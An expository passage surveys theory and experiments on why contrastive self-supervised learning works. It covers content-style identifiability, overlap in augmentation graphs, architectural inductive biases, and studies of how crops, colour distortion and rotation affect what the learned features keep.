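The theorems on eigenfunctions concern which functions are most invariant. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ask instead whether an encoder can recover everything the augmentation leaves unchanged and nothing else.

In their model, a function $h$ generates each image from two blocks of hidden variables, content $c$ and style $s$. An original is $h(c,s)$, and a view is $h(c,\tilde{s})$, with the same content but partly or wholly new style. The blocks may depend on each other. For example, an animal's species might affect the background of its photographs, but changing the background must not change the species.

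The theorem has three main conditions:

- The function $h$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its content and style.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style variable has a chance to change, possibly together with others, and can move to any value in some small region around its current one.

The encoder $g$ has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. It minimises

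$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2\right] - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly. InfoNCE with many negatives approximates a loss of this kind, since it rewards alignment and uniformity. The theorem is that the encoder's output is then an invertible function of the content and does not depend on style.

The proof first constructs an encoder that turns the content into evenly spread outputs. Because this encoder ignores style, its outputs for the two samples in a pair always agree, and because the outputs are evenly spread, no encoder can have higher entropy. Every other minimiser must therefore also have perfect agreement and evenly spread outputs. If such an encoder depended on style anywhere, then under the third condition a style change would alter its output with positive probability, which contradicts perfect agreement.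 The encoder therefore depends only on content, and since its outputs are evenly spread, it cannot map different contents to the same output, so it is invertible.

This model uses the same function $h$ to generate originals and views, but its theorem can still apply to unrealistic views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the theorem also covers the usual case in which both members of a pair are augmented, so we can apply a smooth, invertible map $R$ to both. Composing $h$ with $R$ gives another smooth, invertible function, so the theorem still holds for features of the transformed views. As before, it gives no guarantee for unaltered images.

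The theorem also does not guarantee that a linear probe will work, because weighted sums may not be able to undo the invertible function. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, however, linear regression from the features explained 98% of the variation in content, even when style depended on content. When style depended on content, a flexible regression explained 99% of the variation in content and 80% of that in style, presumably because content predicts much of the style. When all the variables were independent, the flexible regression explained at most 7% of the variation in style.

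### Where the guarantees fail

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested ordinary augmentations on rendered scenes, each with one of seven objects under a coloured spotlight. Because they controlled the rendering, they could make views in two ways, by altering the finished image or by changing the corresponding hidden variables and rendering the scene again. The object's class never changes, so it should count as content in both cases. They trained SimCLR-style encoders with eight outputs and tested how well a linear classifier could name the object:

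| What varies between views | Altering the image | Changing the hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Position (small crops) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Position and colour | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the hidden variables always preserved the class. With small crops alone, the classifier did no better than guessing among seven objects, but the same features predicted the background's hue perfectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that altered images contain variation that no rendered scene has, so an encoder may find new invariances and use them as shortcuts instead of class. Such alterations can also change several hidden variables at once, which may violate the third condition.

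In the bottom row of the table, adding colour distortion to small crops raises the score from 0.14 to 1.00, even though it makes the views less like the originals. This is evidence against blaming the low score on unrealistic images. The distortion stops the encoder from using the background's hue as a shortcut, so it has to rely on the object. The results were mostly similar with Barlow Twins, and there was a similar trend on a dataset of over a million real images of objects moved by a robotic arm.

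Choosing the wrong number of features can cause problems even when every view fits the model. In the simulations, encoders with fewer outputs than content variables learned a mixture of the content. Encoders with more outputs encoded style in the extra ones because this increased the entropy. The right number is unknown for real images.

All of these guarantees also fail if the task depends on what the augmentation varies. The representation trained with small crops and colour distortion, which identified every object, explained only 2% of the variation in the background's hue. Feigin and colleagues give the medical example of a brain scan with a tumour. Cropping can remove the tumour and completely change the scan's interpretation, even though the crop may still look like an ordinary scan.

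## What happens when different images share no views

HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee requires views of the same class to be connected, directly or through chains of other views. If no two original images can produce the same view, the views of each image form a separate piece of the augmentation graph, and grouping these pieces by class does not lower the loss. Researchers disagree about how close real images come to this case and how much it matters.

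### A perfect loss with useless features

Zhang and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, give a counterexample to alignment and uniformity in which the augmentation is so weak that no two originals share a view. There are $N$ originals in $K$ equally large classes. The encoder gives every view of an original the same output and places the outputs of different originals at random over the sphere.

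Alignment is then perfect. With many originals, the outputs also cover the sphere evenly, so uniformity is perfect too and InfoNCE is at its minimum. But every region of the sphere contains roughly equal numbers of outputs from each class, so a classifier that assigns a region to one class is right only about $1/K$ of the time. This argument holds only when $N$ is large compared with the number of features, because a linear probe with enough features can fit any labels.

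The red and blue circles and squares show the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the augmentation changes only brightness, so the four images never share a view. Averaging over positive partners then leaves every function that ignores brightness unchanged. Shape, colour, and the mixed function that is 1 on the red circle and blue square and −1 on the other two images therefore all have eigenvalue 1. The augmentation preserves shape, but an encoder with two features can reach the same loss by learning either the constant and shape or the constant and the mixed function. If it learns the mixed function, a probe can only guess either shape or colour.

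### Chains of shared views

To rule out such cases, Zhang and colleagues use a graph whose nodes are originals rather than views, with a link between two originals if they can produce the same view. They assume that the originals of each class form a connected graph. Let $D$ be the largest number of links needed to get from one original to another in the same class, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between an encoder's outputs on the two views of any positive pair. Let $a$ be the probability that the two views in a positive pair show different classes, which is at most twice the labelling error. With $M$ negatives,

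$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(f) + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{a} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is InfoNCE, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss of a probe whose weights are the mean features of each class. Both are rescaled so that they don't depend on the number of negatives or classes, and $e$ is Euler's number. There is a similar lower bound.

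The proof bounds the distance between outputs one link of a chain at a time. If two original images share a view, the outputs for all their views lie within $\varepsilon$ of the output for the shared view. Each further link adds at most another $\varepsilon$, so the outputs for a whole class lie within roughly $D\varepsilon$ of each other. A view's positive partner is therefore a good substitute for the class mean, a result Arora and colleagues obtained by assuming independence.

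The counterexample has no links, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even though $\varepsilon$ is zero. The two losses are equal if instead every class is connected, alignment is perfect, views never change class, and there are unlimited negatives.

The bound is loose in between. With ten classes and outputs of length one, the class-mean probe has a cross-entropy of about 2.30 if the features are useless and 1.38 at best, a range of 0.92. If one pair in a hundred shows two different classes, the term $4\sqrt{a}$ is 0.4. A radius $D$ of 2 and a worst-case distance $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 add another 0.4. Stronger augmentation can reduce $D$ by shortening the chains, but it can also increase $\varepsilon$ because positive pairs become harder to align.

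### How strong the augmentation must be

To study the effect of strength, Zhang and colleagues place the originals of each class around a centre on a sphere and create views by adding uniform noise of strength $r$. There are four regimes:

| Regime | Noise strength $r$ | Links between originals |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Below the smallest distance between two originals of a class | None |
| Partial overlap | Between the smallest and largest such distance | Some pairs within a class |
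| Full overlap | Above the largest such distance, but below half the distance between the closest class centres | All pairs within a class, none between classes |
| Overlap between classes | Above half the distance between the closest centres | Pairs from different classes too |

Full overlap is possible only if the classes are compact and far apart, but the theorem requires only that each class be connected. The paper states that partial overlap guarantees this, but its definition counts a single linked pair as partial overlap, and one pair need not connect a whole class. A separate theorem estimates the augmentation strength at which a whole class becomes connected. Adding original images lowers this threshold, but only slightly when the data have many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, ten times as many images lower it by only a few per cent.

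Simple noise strong enough to connect images would therefore often change their class. Zhang and colleagues think this is why people use crops and colour distortion, which can change an image greatly without changing what it shows.

They tested the regimes on two patches of points at opposite poles of a sphere, one patch per class. As the noise grew, accuracy first rose and then fell to chance level (50%). It was highest at $r = 0.5$, where any two points in a class were at most two links apart and no link joined the classes.

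They then trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with random crops of different sizes:

| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Accuracy | Links between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 25% | Most images have none |
| 8% to 100% (the usual range) | 75% | 96.4% are within a class |
| 1% to 3% | 29% | 87.6% are between classes |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so about 90% of random pairs of images come from different classes. The links for the smallest crops are therefore hardly better than random ones.

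The accuracies fit the theory well, but the links are weaker evidence. Nobody can list every view of an image, so Zhang and colleagues made 20 views of each test image and linked two images if their closest views had similar features in a pretrained network. Such a network tends to give images of the same class similar features, which could by itself produce many links within classes. A link also shows only that two views have similar features, whereas the theorem requires the views to be identical.

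### Scoring overlap without labels

Zhang and colleagues also turned the idea into a score for choosing augmentations, the average confusion ratio (ACR). ACR is the share of views that are at least as close in feature space to the nearest view of any other original as to the farthest view of their own original.

ACR rises steadily with crop strength, whereas accuracy rises and then falls, so ACR alone cannot identify the best strength. Its change during training is more informative. With very weak crops it starts low and soon drops to zero, because telling the originals apart is easy. With suitable crops it starts high and falls only gradually. The average relative confusion (ARC) captures this change:

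$$\mathrm{ARC} = \frac{1-\mathrm{ACR}_{\text{final}}}{1-\mathrm{ACR}_{\text{initial}}}.$$

In the experiments, "initial" means after one pass through the data and "final" means after 200. If ACR falls from 0.9 to 0.4, ARC is 0.6/0.1 = 6. ARC is only about 1.1 for a weak augmentation that takes ACR from 0.1 to 0, and 2 for an extreme one that takes it from 0.95 to 0.9. ARC is therefore highest when different originals look alike at first but the encoder learns to separate many of them.

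ARC followed accuracy closely across six types of augmentation and different strengths of cropping and colour distortion, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Outliers made it less reliable among the most accurate encoders, which were trained with aggressive augmentation. If one crop of a car happens to resemble a crop of a horse more than it resembles another crop of the same car, ACR counts this as overlap, although the two images have nothing meaningful in common.

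The definition uses maximum and minimum distances, so the score is sensitive to single odd crops. Using the smallest distance for both comparisons fixed the problem for accurate encoders but missed real overlap under weak augmentation. Means or medians worked well throughout. Over 33 augmentation settings on CIFAR-10, the generalised score had a correlation of 0.954 with accuracy, compared with 0.905 for an older label-free test that measures how well a probe can recognise image rotations. The contrastive loss predicted accuracy poorly, staying mostly between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

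These correlations are for recognising objects. Like the $\tau$ score of Zhai and colleagues, ARC cannot show which features survive.

### The objection that real views hardly overlap

Saunshi and colleagues argue that overlap may not explain the success of contrastive learning at all. They first generalise the counterexample. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely originals in two equally large classes, and no two share a view. Then for any encoder with $d$ features, where $d$ is small compared with $N$, there is another encoder whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose linear probe error is at least

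$$\frac12 - O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

With a million originals and 128 features, the square root is about 0.04, so, ignoring a constant factor, the probe does little better than guessing.

The construction randomly reassigns the first encoder's features among the originals. For example, every view of a certain dog might get the features of an aeroplane, and that aeroplane's views the features of a cat. Views of one original still agree with each other, and different originals are as far apart as before, so the loss does not rise. But the features are no longer related to the classes, and a probe with few features can fit only a tiny fraction of all possible labellings. If the outputs must have a fixed length, the proof also needs the views of different originals to match up one to one, as they do when the same random crop and colour settings can apply to any image.

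When views are disjoint, no guarantee based only on the original images, the augmentation, the number of features and the value of the loss can be useful, because it would also have to hold for the shuffled encoder.

A little overlap doesn't help much. Suppose a classifier can name the original from a single view with error $\eta$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the $d+1$ largest eigenvalues are then all at least

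$$1 - \frac{2\eta}{1-d/N}.$$

To see whether this applies to photographs, they trained a network for each CIFAR-10 class to identify which of the 5,000 training images a view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. With $\eta = 0.005$, $N = 5{,}000$ and $d = 128$, the eigenvalues above are at least 0.99. HaoChen and colleagues' proof bounds the probe's squared error by the labelling error divided by one minus such an eigenvalue, so the bound is nearly 100 times the labelling error. A labelling error of 0.3% is enough to make the bound larger than the squared error of a constant guess.

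This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to a training set. It doesn't clearly refute the theorem itself, which uses a graph of all possible originals. Telling 5,000 particular images apart is much easier than telling a photograph from every other photograph that someone could have taken, including one taken a moment later, so the full graph may well be connected even if the training images are not. But the encoder trains only on a sample, so something must make it treat the unconnected images in that sample alike, and the architecture is an obvious candidate.

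### What different architectures do with disjoint views

Saunshi and colleagues' artificial task, on which a linear encoder beat a two-layer network, shows precisely how the architecture matters. Each original is a string of plus and minus ones. The augmentation leaves the first $k$ entries alone and multiplies all the others by the same random number $t$ between 0 and 1. The label depends only on the first $k$ entries. Different originals never share a view, because the signs of a view's entries identify its original.

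| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss but very different accuracy. Penalising large weights raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points with almost no change in the loss, so accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

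A short calculation explains why the linear encoder succeeds. Suppose the augmentation rescales an entry, multiplying it by independent random numbers $t$ and $t'$ in two views of the same original. The average product of the entry's two values is $\mathbb{E}[t]\,\mathbb{E}[t'] = 1/4$, and its average square is $\mathbb{E}[t^2] = 1/3$. The ratio, 0.75, acts as an eigenvalue among linear functions, and for the unchanged entries it is 1. A linear encoder with $k$ features therefore does best by keeping the unchanged entries. A more flexible encoder can use the sign of a rescaled entry, which never changes between views and so also has eigenvalue 1. The loss then doesn't favor the entries that matter over these signs.

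Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the label equals one of the unchanged entries, a linear encoder's probe error is at most $32k$ times the gap between its spectral loss and the lowest that any linear encoder achieves. They derive this from a general theorem for encoders that take weighted sums of fixed features.

Another experiment compared three image architectures on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, while the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer divide the image into patches and have fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised. With SimCLR's full augmentations, all three had similar accuracy at a given loss, but their accuracies differed more without random crops.

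The differences were largest when Saunshi and colleagues marked every image and its views with a few barely noticeable pseudorandom pixels that identified the original. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but their features were almost useless for classification. ResNet-18 did not use the pixels and classified well, although its loss was far from the minimum. All the losses and accuracies were measured on unseen data, so overfitting to the training images does not explain the gap.

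This is the clearest evidence that contrastive learning can work without any overlap. It doesn't show that ordinary training works that way, since ordinary images have no identifying pixels. Bad solutions also exist under SimCLR's full augmentations, even if ordinary training avoids them. The similar results there might suggest that the architecture hardly matters, but when Saunshi and colleagues tested this by deliberately changing the training procedure, with a small change to the ResNet, they obtained encoders with a low loss and poor accuracy.

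Experiments on text gave similar results. They used news articles on four topics and compared three encoders: an average of word vectors, a recurrent network and a transformer. The word average reached about 90% accuracy with each of four augmentations, though its contrastive loss was somewhat higher. When the augmentation deleted 30% of the words, the transformer reached a very low loss but failed to classify the articles by topic. Shuffling the remaining words improved its accuracy, but it still did worse than the word average.

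In another test, both the recurrent network and the transformer failed when each view was one half of an article, but did well when the full article was also a possible view. This is hard to reconcile with a theory based on overlap, because including full articles makes it less likely that two different articles share a view. A further check indicated that the improvement was not simply due to training on full articles, which the encoders also receive at test time.

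### Counting only the clusters that a network can represent

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) revises the theory of the augmentation graph to account for the encoder's architecture. The graph may have an enormous number of separate pieces, but an encoder can only learn groupings that its architecture can represent. The revised theory therefore judges how well connected a cluster is by how hard it is for those encoders to split it while keeping views of the same image together.

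For a cluster $S$ of views and a function $g$, they define

$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]},$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair within $S$, and $x$ and $x'$ are independent views from $S$. If $S$ consists of two unconnected halves and $g$ takes a different constant value on each, then $Q_S(g) = 0$. If the architecture cannot produce such a function, the smallest value it can achieve may still be well above zero. Let $\beta$ be the smallest value over all clusters and all weighted sums of features that the encoder can produce.

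Suppose there are $m$ clusters, each within one class of the later task, and the encoder can represent all of them. Let $a$ now be the probability that a positive pair falls into two different clusters. The best encoder with exactly $m$ features then allows a probe with squared error at most

$$\frac{a}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-a},$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equal clusters, $a = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 0.01. If the encoder can represent any function, $\beta$ measures the true connections within each cluster, and the result becomes a special case of the earlier theory.

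Some useful groupings don't fit this description. For example, each of the four images under changes of brightness can be described by two numbers, 1 or −1 for shape and 1 or −1 for colour. A linear function of these numbers plus a constant cannot pick out a single image, so the encoder cannot represent the individual images as clusters. The circles aren't a suitable cluster either, because a linear function can split them by colour while giving positive partners the same value, which makes $\beta$ zero.

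HaoChen and Ma therefore prove a stronger theorem that counts functions instead of clusters. It assumes that the encoder can produce $m$ independent functions that hardly change between positive partners, and that any other such function it can produce is a weighted sum of these. An encoder with $m$ features then learns those functions. In the example, they are the constant, shape and colour. A linear encoder cannot produce the product of shape and colour, the mixed function that caused the earlier problem, so three features are sure to support both tasks. An unrestricted encoder can produce the product too, so it would need four features.

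The number of features saved by restricting the encoder grows quickly with the length of the input. For strings of 20 signs, where the augmentation leaves three signs unchanged and shrinks the others, three features from a linear encoder are enough to recover any one of the unchanged signs without error. An unrestricted encoder with up to 524,288 features can minimise the loss and still leave a probe doing no better than always predicting zero. A one-layer ReLU network needs eight features, but a probe on them can predict any label that depends only on the three unchanged signs.

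Another example assumes only that the encoder's output cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs. Many small, unconnected pieces that lie close together then count as one cluster, as long as different classes are far enough apart. This is probably the most relevant case for photographs, since photos of two dogs may produce very similar views but never identical ones. The assumption would also make Zhang and colleagues' measurement more meaningful, because similarity in a network's features could matter more than exact overlap.

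The theory assumes that the architecture can represent the right functions and cannot represent the wrong ones. That is easy to verify for linear encoders but not for deep networks. HaoChen and Ma report a test in which ResNet-18 could represent only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10, yet Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell 5,000 images of one class apart almost perfectly. Both results can hold, because representing a cluster requires a nearly constant output on it, which is harder than giving the right class the highest score. But they suggest that the limits come partly from training, which may favour smooth functions over abrupt ones that the network could also represent. These theorems, like the earlier ones, do not account for such preferences.

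Another limitation is that the theorems require the number of features to match the number of clusters or functions exactly, and nobody knows that number for real images. HaoChen and Ma warn that with a restricted architecture, extra features may include many wrong ones and still omit the right ones.

### When a graph from limited data is good enough

Li and Neuman's convergence theorem (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) addresses the gap between a training set and the graph of all possible views. It applies to Gaussian noise around a smooth surface of dimension $m$. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any original into any view, so the overlap between two originals is never zero, though it is negligible when they are far apart.

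Their graph links two views only if they lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Here $\varepsilon$ is a parameter chosen when building the graph, not a measure of alignment. A link's weight depends on how many originals lie near both views. For the graph to converge, $\varepsilon$ must shrink as data are added, because long links blur the shape of the surface, but slowly enough that each view keeps enough neighbours. The noise must be much smaller than $\varepsilon$, at most of order $\varepsilon^3$. In their dumbbell simulation, $\varepsilon$ was about 0.25 and the noise about 0.016. The number of views per original must also be limited, because too many views of one original would add little independent information.

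Under these conditions, a ReLU network can approximate the leading eigenvectors. Its depth needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of views $n$. Its width grows roughly as $n^{m/(m+4)}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the surface, so on a 20-dimensional surface, ten times as many views require a network about seven times as wide. These rates depend mainly on the dimension of the surface and little on the number of pixels.

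The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training finds it. In experiments, the noise level derived from the theory gave 91.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.36% on CIFAR-100 after 800 passes through the data, both within half a percentage point of HaoChen and colleagues' results. After 200 passes, the new method was almost four points behind on CIFAR-100. The theory may save some tuning, but there is no sign that it leads to better features.

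The augmentation also plays a different role in this setting. The noise is equally strong in every direction, and in the limit the learned functions depend only on the shape of the surface and how densely the originals cover it. If images vary more in lighting than in object type, the leading functions may well describe lighting. Li and Neuman point out that this noise makes features stable under small changes but does not impose a particular invariance. They expect the analysis to apply to other small changes, such as slight shifts and rotations. Strong colour distortions and crops that keep 8% of a photograph are far outside that range, so for commonly used augmentations the connection between training images remains an assumption.

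## Experiments that change the augmentations and measure what the features lose

Li and Neuman's analysis does not cover crops or colour distortion, and nobody can compute the eigenfunctions of these augmentations for real photographs. Researchers can instead train several encoders that differ only in their augmentations, and compare how well probes do on tasks that need different features. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use SimCLR or MoCo, a similar contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches.

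### Augmentations in pairs

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind when they introduced SimCLR. They trained encoders on ImageNet with single transformations and with pairs, drawn from crops, rotations, colour distortion, blur and others. No single transformation produced good features, even though the network learned to identify the positive partner (the other augmented view of the same image) almost perfectly. Combining two transformations made the partner harder to identify but produced much better features. Cropping with colour distortion was the best pair. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, quote an accuracy of 56.3% for this pair, compared with 18.8% for colour distortion alone.

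The likely reason is that a network trained only on crops can match views by colour without recognising any object. Most crops of a beach photograph contain similar blues and yellows, and crops of a forest photograph contain similar greens. Chen and colleagues plotted colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity, for several crops of two photographs and found that the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. Colour distortion removes this shortcut by making the histograms of two crops differ.

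Chen and colleagues offered this as a conjecture. Experiments on rendered scenes by von Kügelgen and colleagues support it, because features trained on small crops predicted the background's hue perfectly but could not identify the object. The result also fits the eigenvalue account. With crops alone, a function such as average blueness hardly changes between views, so its eigenvalue is near 1. Colour distortion lowers that eigenvalue, so functions that depend on shape or texture rank higher.

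In a further test, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the colour distortion and trained a second set of networks with labels:

| Colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of full strength | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| One quarter | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| One half | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Full strength | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Full strength with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |

Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR but slightly reduced the accuracy of supervised networks, although longer training would recover about half a percentage point of that drop. Labels already discourage a network from relying on the colour histogram, so distortion is less useful in supervised training. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations optimised for supervised learning, gave the best supervised accuracy (77.1%) but only 61.1% with SimCLR.

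Stronger augmentations do not always improve the features. Wang and Qi (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Stronger Augmentations*, randomly combined 14 transformations, including shears, rotations and inverted colours. Using the resulting images directly as views in the contrastive loss made the features worse. They attribute this to distortions severe enough to hide which image a view came from.

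### Why colour distortion needs cropping

Cui and colleagues tried to explain the effect of particular augmentations with a new error bound. It limits the classification loss on unaltered images by the contrastive loss plus, among other terms, two distances between features:

$$\mathbb{E}\min_{a'}\lVert f(a(\bar{x})) - f(a'(\bar{x}'))\rVert + \mathbb{E}\max_{a,a'}\lVert f(a(\bar{x}')) - f(a'(\bar{x}'))\rVert.$$

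Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}'$ are two originals of the same class, and $a$ and $a'$ are augmentations. The left distance is from a view of one image to the nearest view of the other, and the right distance is between the two least similar views of a single image. The sum has this form if the features of an original equal the average over its views. Without that assumption, the right distance counts five times. The bound doesn't require two images to produce exactly the same view, so it avoids the objection that real views hardly ever coincide.

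Stronger augmentation usually shrinks the distance on the left and increases the distance on the right. Cui and colleagues explain how by treating an image as a patchwork of areas, such as the wheels and windscreen of a car. A small crop may show only a wheel, and some crop of another car will show a wheel too. Changing the brightness can bring those two crops closer still. But if each view shows a whole car, changing the colour cannot line up the wheels of one car with those of another. This would explain why colour distortion does so little without cropping.

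They calculate that colour distortion halves the bound on the distance between two crops that each show the same kind of area. This step doesn't quite work, because it uses a different brightness factor for every pixel, whereas the augmentation applies one factor to a whole colour channel. The argument is better read as an intuition than as a proof about real colour distortion.

Their experiments are more convincing. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for 1,000 epochs, varying either the range of crop sizes or the probability of colour distortion. As expected, the two distances moved in opposite directions, whether measured between raw pixels or between learned features. The setting with the smallest sum of distances also had the highest probe accuracy. Since the distance on the left depends on which images share a class, a different setting could be best for another task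 with the same images.

### Tasks that need colour or orientation

Many tasks depend on something that the usual augmentations change. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that identifying birds often requires colour, and that telling the time of day from a photograph requires brightness. It argues that invariance alone cannot explain why augmentation works. Converting every image to greyscale would give full invariance to hue, but people generally avoid this because they want to keep some colour information. The eigenvalue account is consistent with this, since it ranks functions by how much augmentation changes them instead of either keeping or removing them.

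Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the cost of an augmentation directly. They trained MoCo on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without random rotations by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. One linear probe then had to name the object in an upright photograph, and another had to say which of four ways a photograph was turned:

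| Training | Naming the rotation | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Training with labels | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Rotating the views separately lowered accuracy on the rotation task by almost 18 points, where random guessing would score 25%. It also slightly lowered accuracy on object classification, which shows that an augmentation can hurt even when it leaves the class unchanged.

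The version with equal angles is harder to reconcile with the eigenvalue account. Suppose all the original photographs are upright. If each view gets its own rotation, the orientation of one view provides no information about its partner's. A function of orientation with its mean subtracted then averages to 0 over positive partners, so its eigenvalue is 0. If both views get the same rotation, orientation never changes within a pair and the eigenvalue is 1. Going from 0 to 1 is the largest change the theory allows, yet accuracy rose by only 2.2 points.

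One possible explanation is that an eigenvalue of 1 makes orientation only one of many functions the encoder could keep. Orientation also does little to identify the positive partner, because thousands of the negatives in MoCo's queue have the same orientation. The theory doesn't determine the outputs of the encoder trained without rotation on rotated photographs, since none of them occurred as views, so its 61.1% depends on how the network extrapolates.

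Xiao and colleagues also tested colour, using a network with several output branches. One branch learned to ignore every augmentation, while each of the others stayed sensitive to one. The fully invariant branch scored 38.5% at identifying 1,010 species in the iNaturalist collection. Adding the colour branch raised this to 42.9%, but added only 1.2 points on the ImageNet classes. This agrees with the idea that colour matters more for telling species apart. However, adding a texture branch instead of the colour branch raised the species score to 43.0%, so some of the improvement may come from having more features.

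### Finding landmarks and naming objects

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, split the usual augmentations into two groups. They trained one MoCo encoder only with crops and flips, another only with colour changes and blur, and a third with the full default set. All three trained on ImageNet for 200 epochs. Linear probes then had to classify images or locate points on faces and bodies. The scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and, for the others, the share of variation that the probe explains:

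| Task | Default | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Caltech101 objects | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Body pose (Leeds Sports Pose) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

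On 300W, training with crops and flips gave worse features than no training at all. Cropping moves a nose or an eye to a different place in each view, so the loss discourages features that record its position. The encoder trained without crops did far better. But the default augmentations were best for body pose, and on CelebA they did nearly as well as training without crops.

The low score on flowers is more likely due to the absence of crops than to the loss of colour, since the default encoder trained with the same colour changes and scored 0.83. When both views show the whole photograph, the network can match them by layout and learn little about what distinguishes one flower from another. This is the reverse of the histogram shortcut, where crops without colour distortion let the network match views by colour.

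Ericsson and Gouk also tested invariance without a task, by comparing the features of 1,000 photographs before and after a change. After a shift in hue, the cosine similarity was 0.99 for the encoder trained on colour and blur but only 0.42 for the one trained on crops and flips. After a rotation, it was 0.09 for the colour-and-blur encoder and 0.70 for the crop-and-flip encoder, although neither had trained on rotations. The learned invariance therefore extends to related changes. The theorems don't cover this because they concern only the views used in training.

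Some of this invariance carries over to real-world changes. The encoder trained on crops and flips had an average similarity of 0.88 for pairs of photographs showing an object from different angles, compared with 0.64 for the encoder trained on colour and blur. The crop-and-flip encoder was also more invariant when a spotlight moved around an object, even though this seems like a change of appearance. Ericsson and Gouk note that moving the light hides different parts of the object, so its effect may resemble that of a crop.

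### What a linear probe can miss

Another test by Ericsson and Gouk helps to show whether a low probe score means that the features have lost the information. They used rendered scenes with known properties and fitted kernel ridge regression, which can capture nonlinear relationships between features and target. With features from the encoder trained on colour and blur augmentations, the regression explained 22% of the variation in the spotlight's colour, 56% in the object's and 88% in the background's. The features had therefore lost most of the information about the spotlight's colour but kept much of it about the background's, despite the training against colour.

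The encoder trained on crops and flips also explained 84% to 91% of the variation in the object's position, so its failure on facial landmarks does not prove that it discards position altogether. A linear probe might have done worse than kernel regression on the rendered scenes, but without both scores for the same task, we cannot tell how much of the failure is due to the probe.

The projection head may also discard information that the encoder still holds. This is one plausible reason why Xiao and colleagues' probe predicted rotation with 43.3% accuracy, well above chance, even though the theory gives orientation an eigenvalue of 0.

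### The same crop in a different dataset

The effect of an augmentation also depends on the images it is applied to. A typical ImageNet photograph has a single object near the centre, so most crops show part of it. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a sofa and another a table. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that contrastive training then makes the features of sofas and tables more similar.

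To test this, they trained MoCo on 118,000 scenes from the COCO collection and, separately, on 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO photographs. They also trained it on a similar number of ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier then had to recognise objects in Pascal VOC, either in full photographs or in images cropped to one object. The scores are mean average precision, which rewards ranking the right images first:

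| Training images | Full photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.39 | 71.94 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.60 | 75.29 |
| One tenth of ImageNet | 62.32 | 73.85 |

Training on scenes gave the best result for full photographs but the worst for single objects. In a full photograph, a classifier can use the rest of the room as evidence for a sofa, but without the room it has to distinguish the objects themselves.

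This fits the eigenvalue account well. Random crops of living rooms often change the value of a function that separates sofas from tables, but rarely change the value of one that separates living rooms from streets. The same crop settings also cause much more labelling error for scenes than for centred objects.

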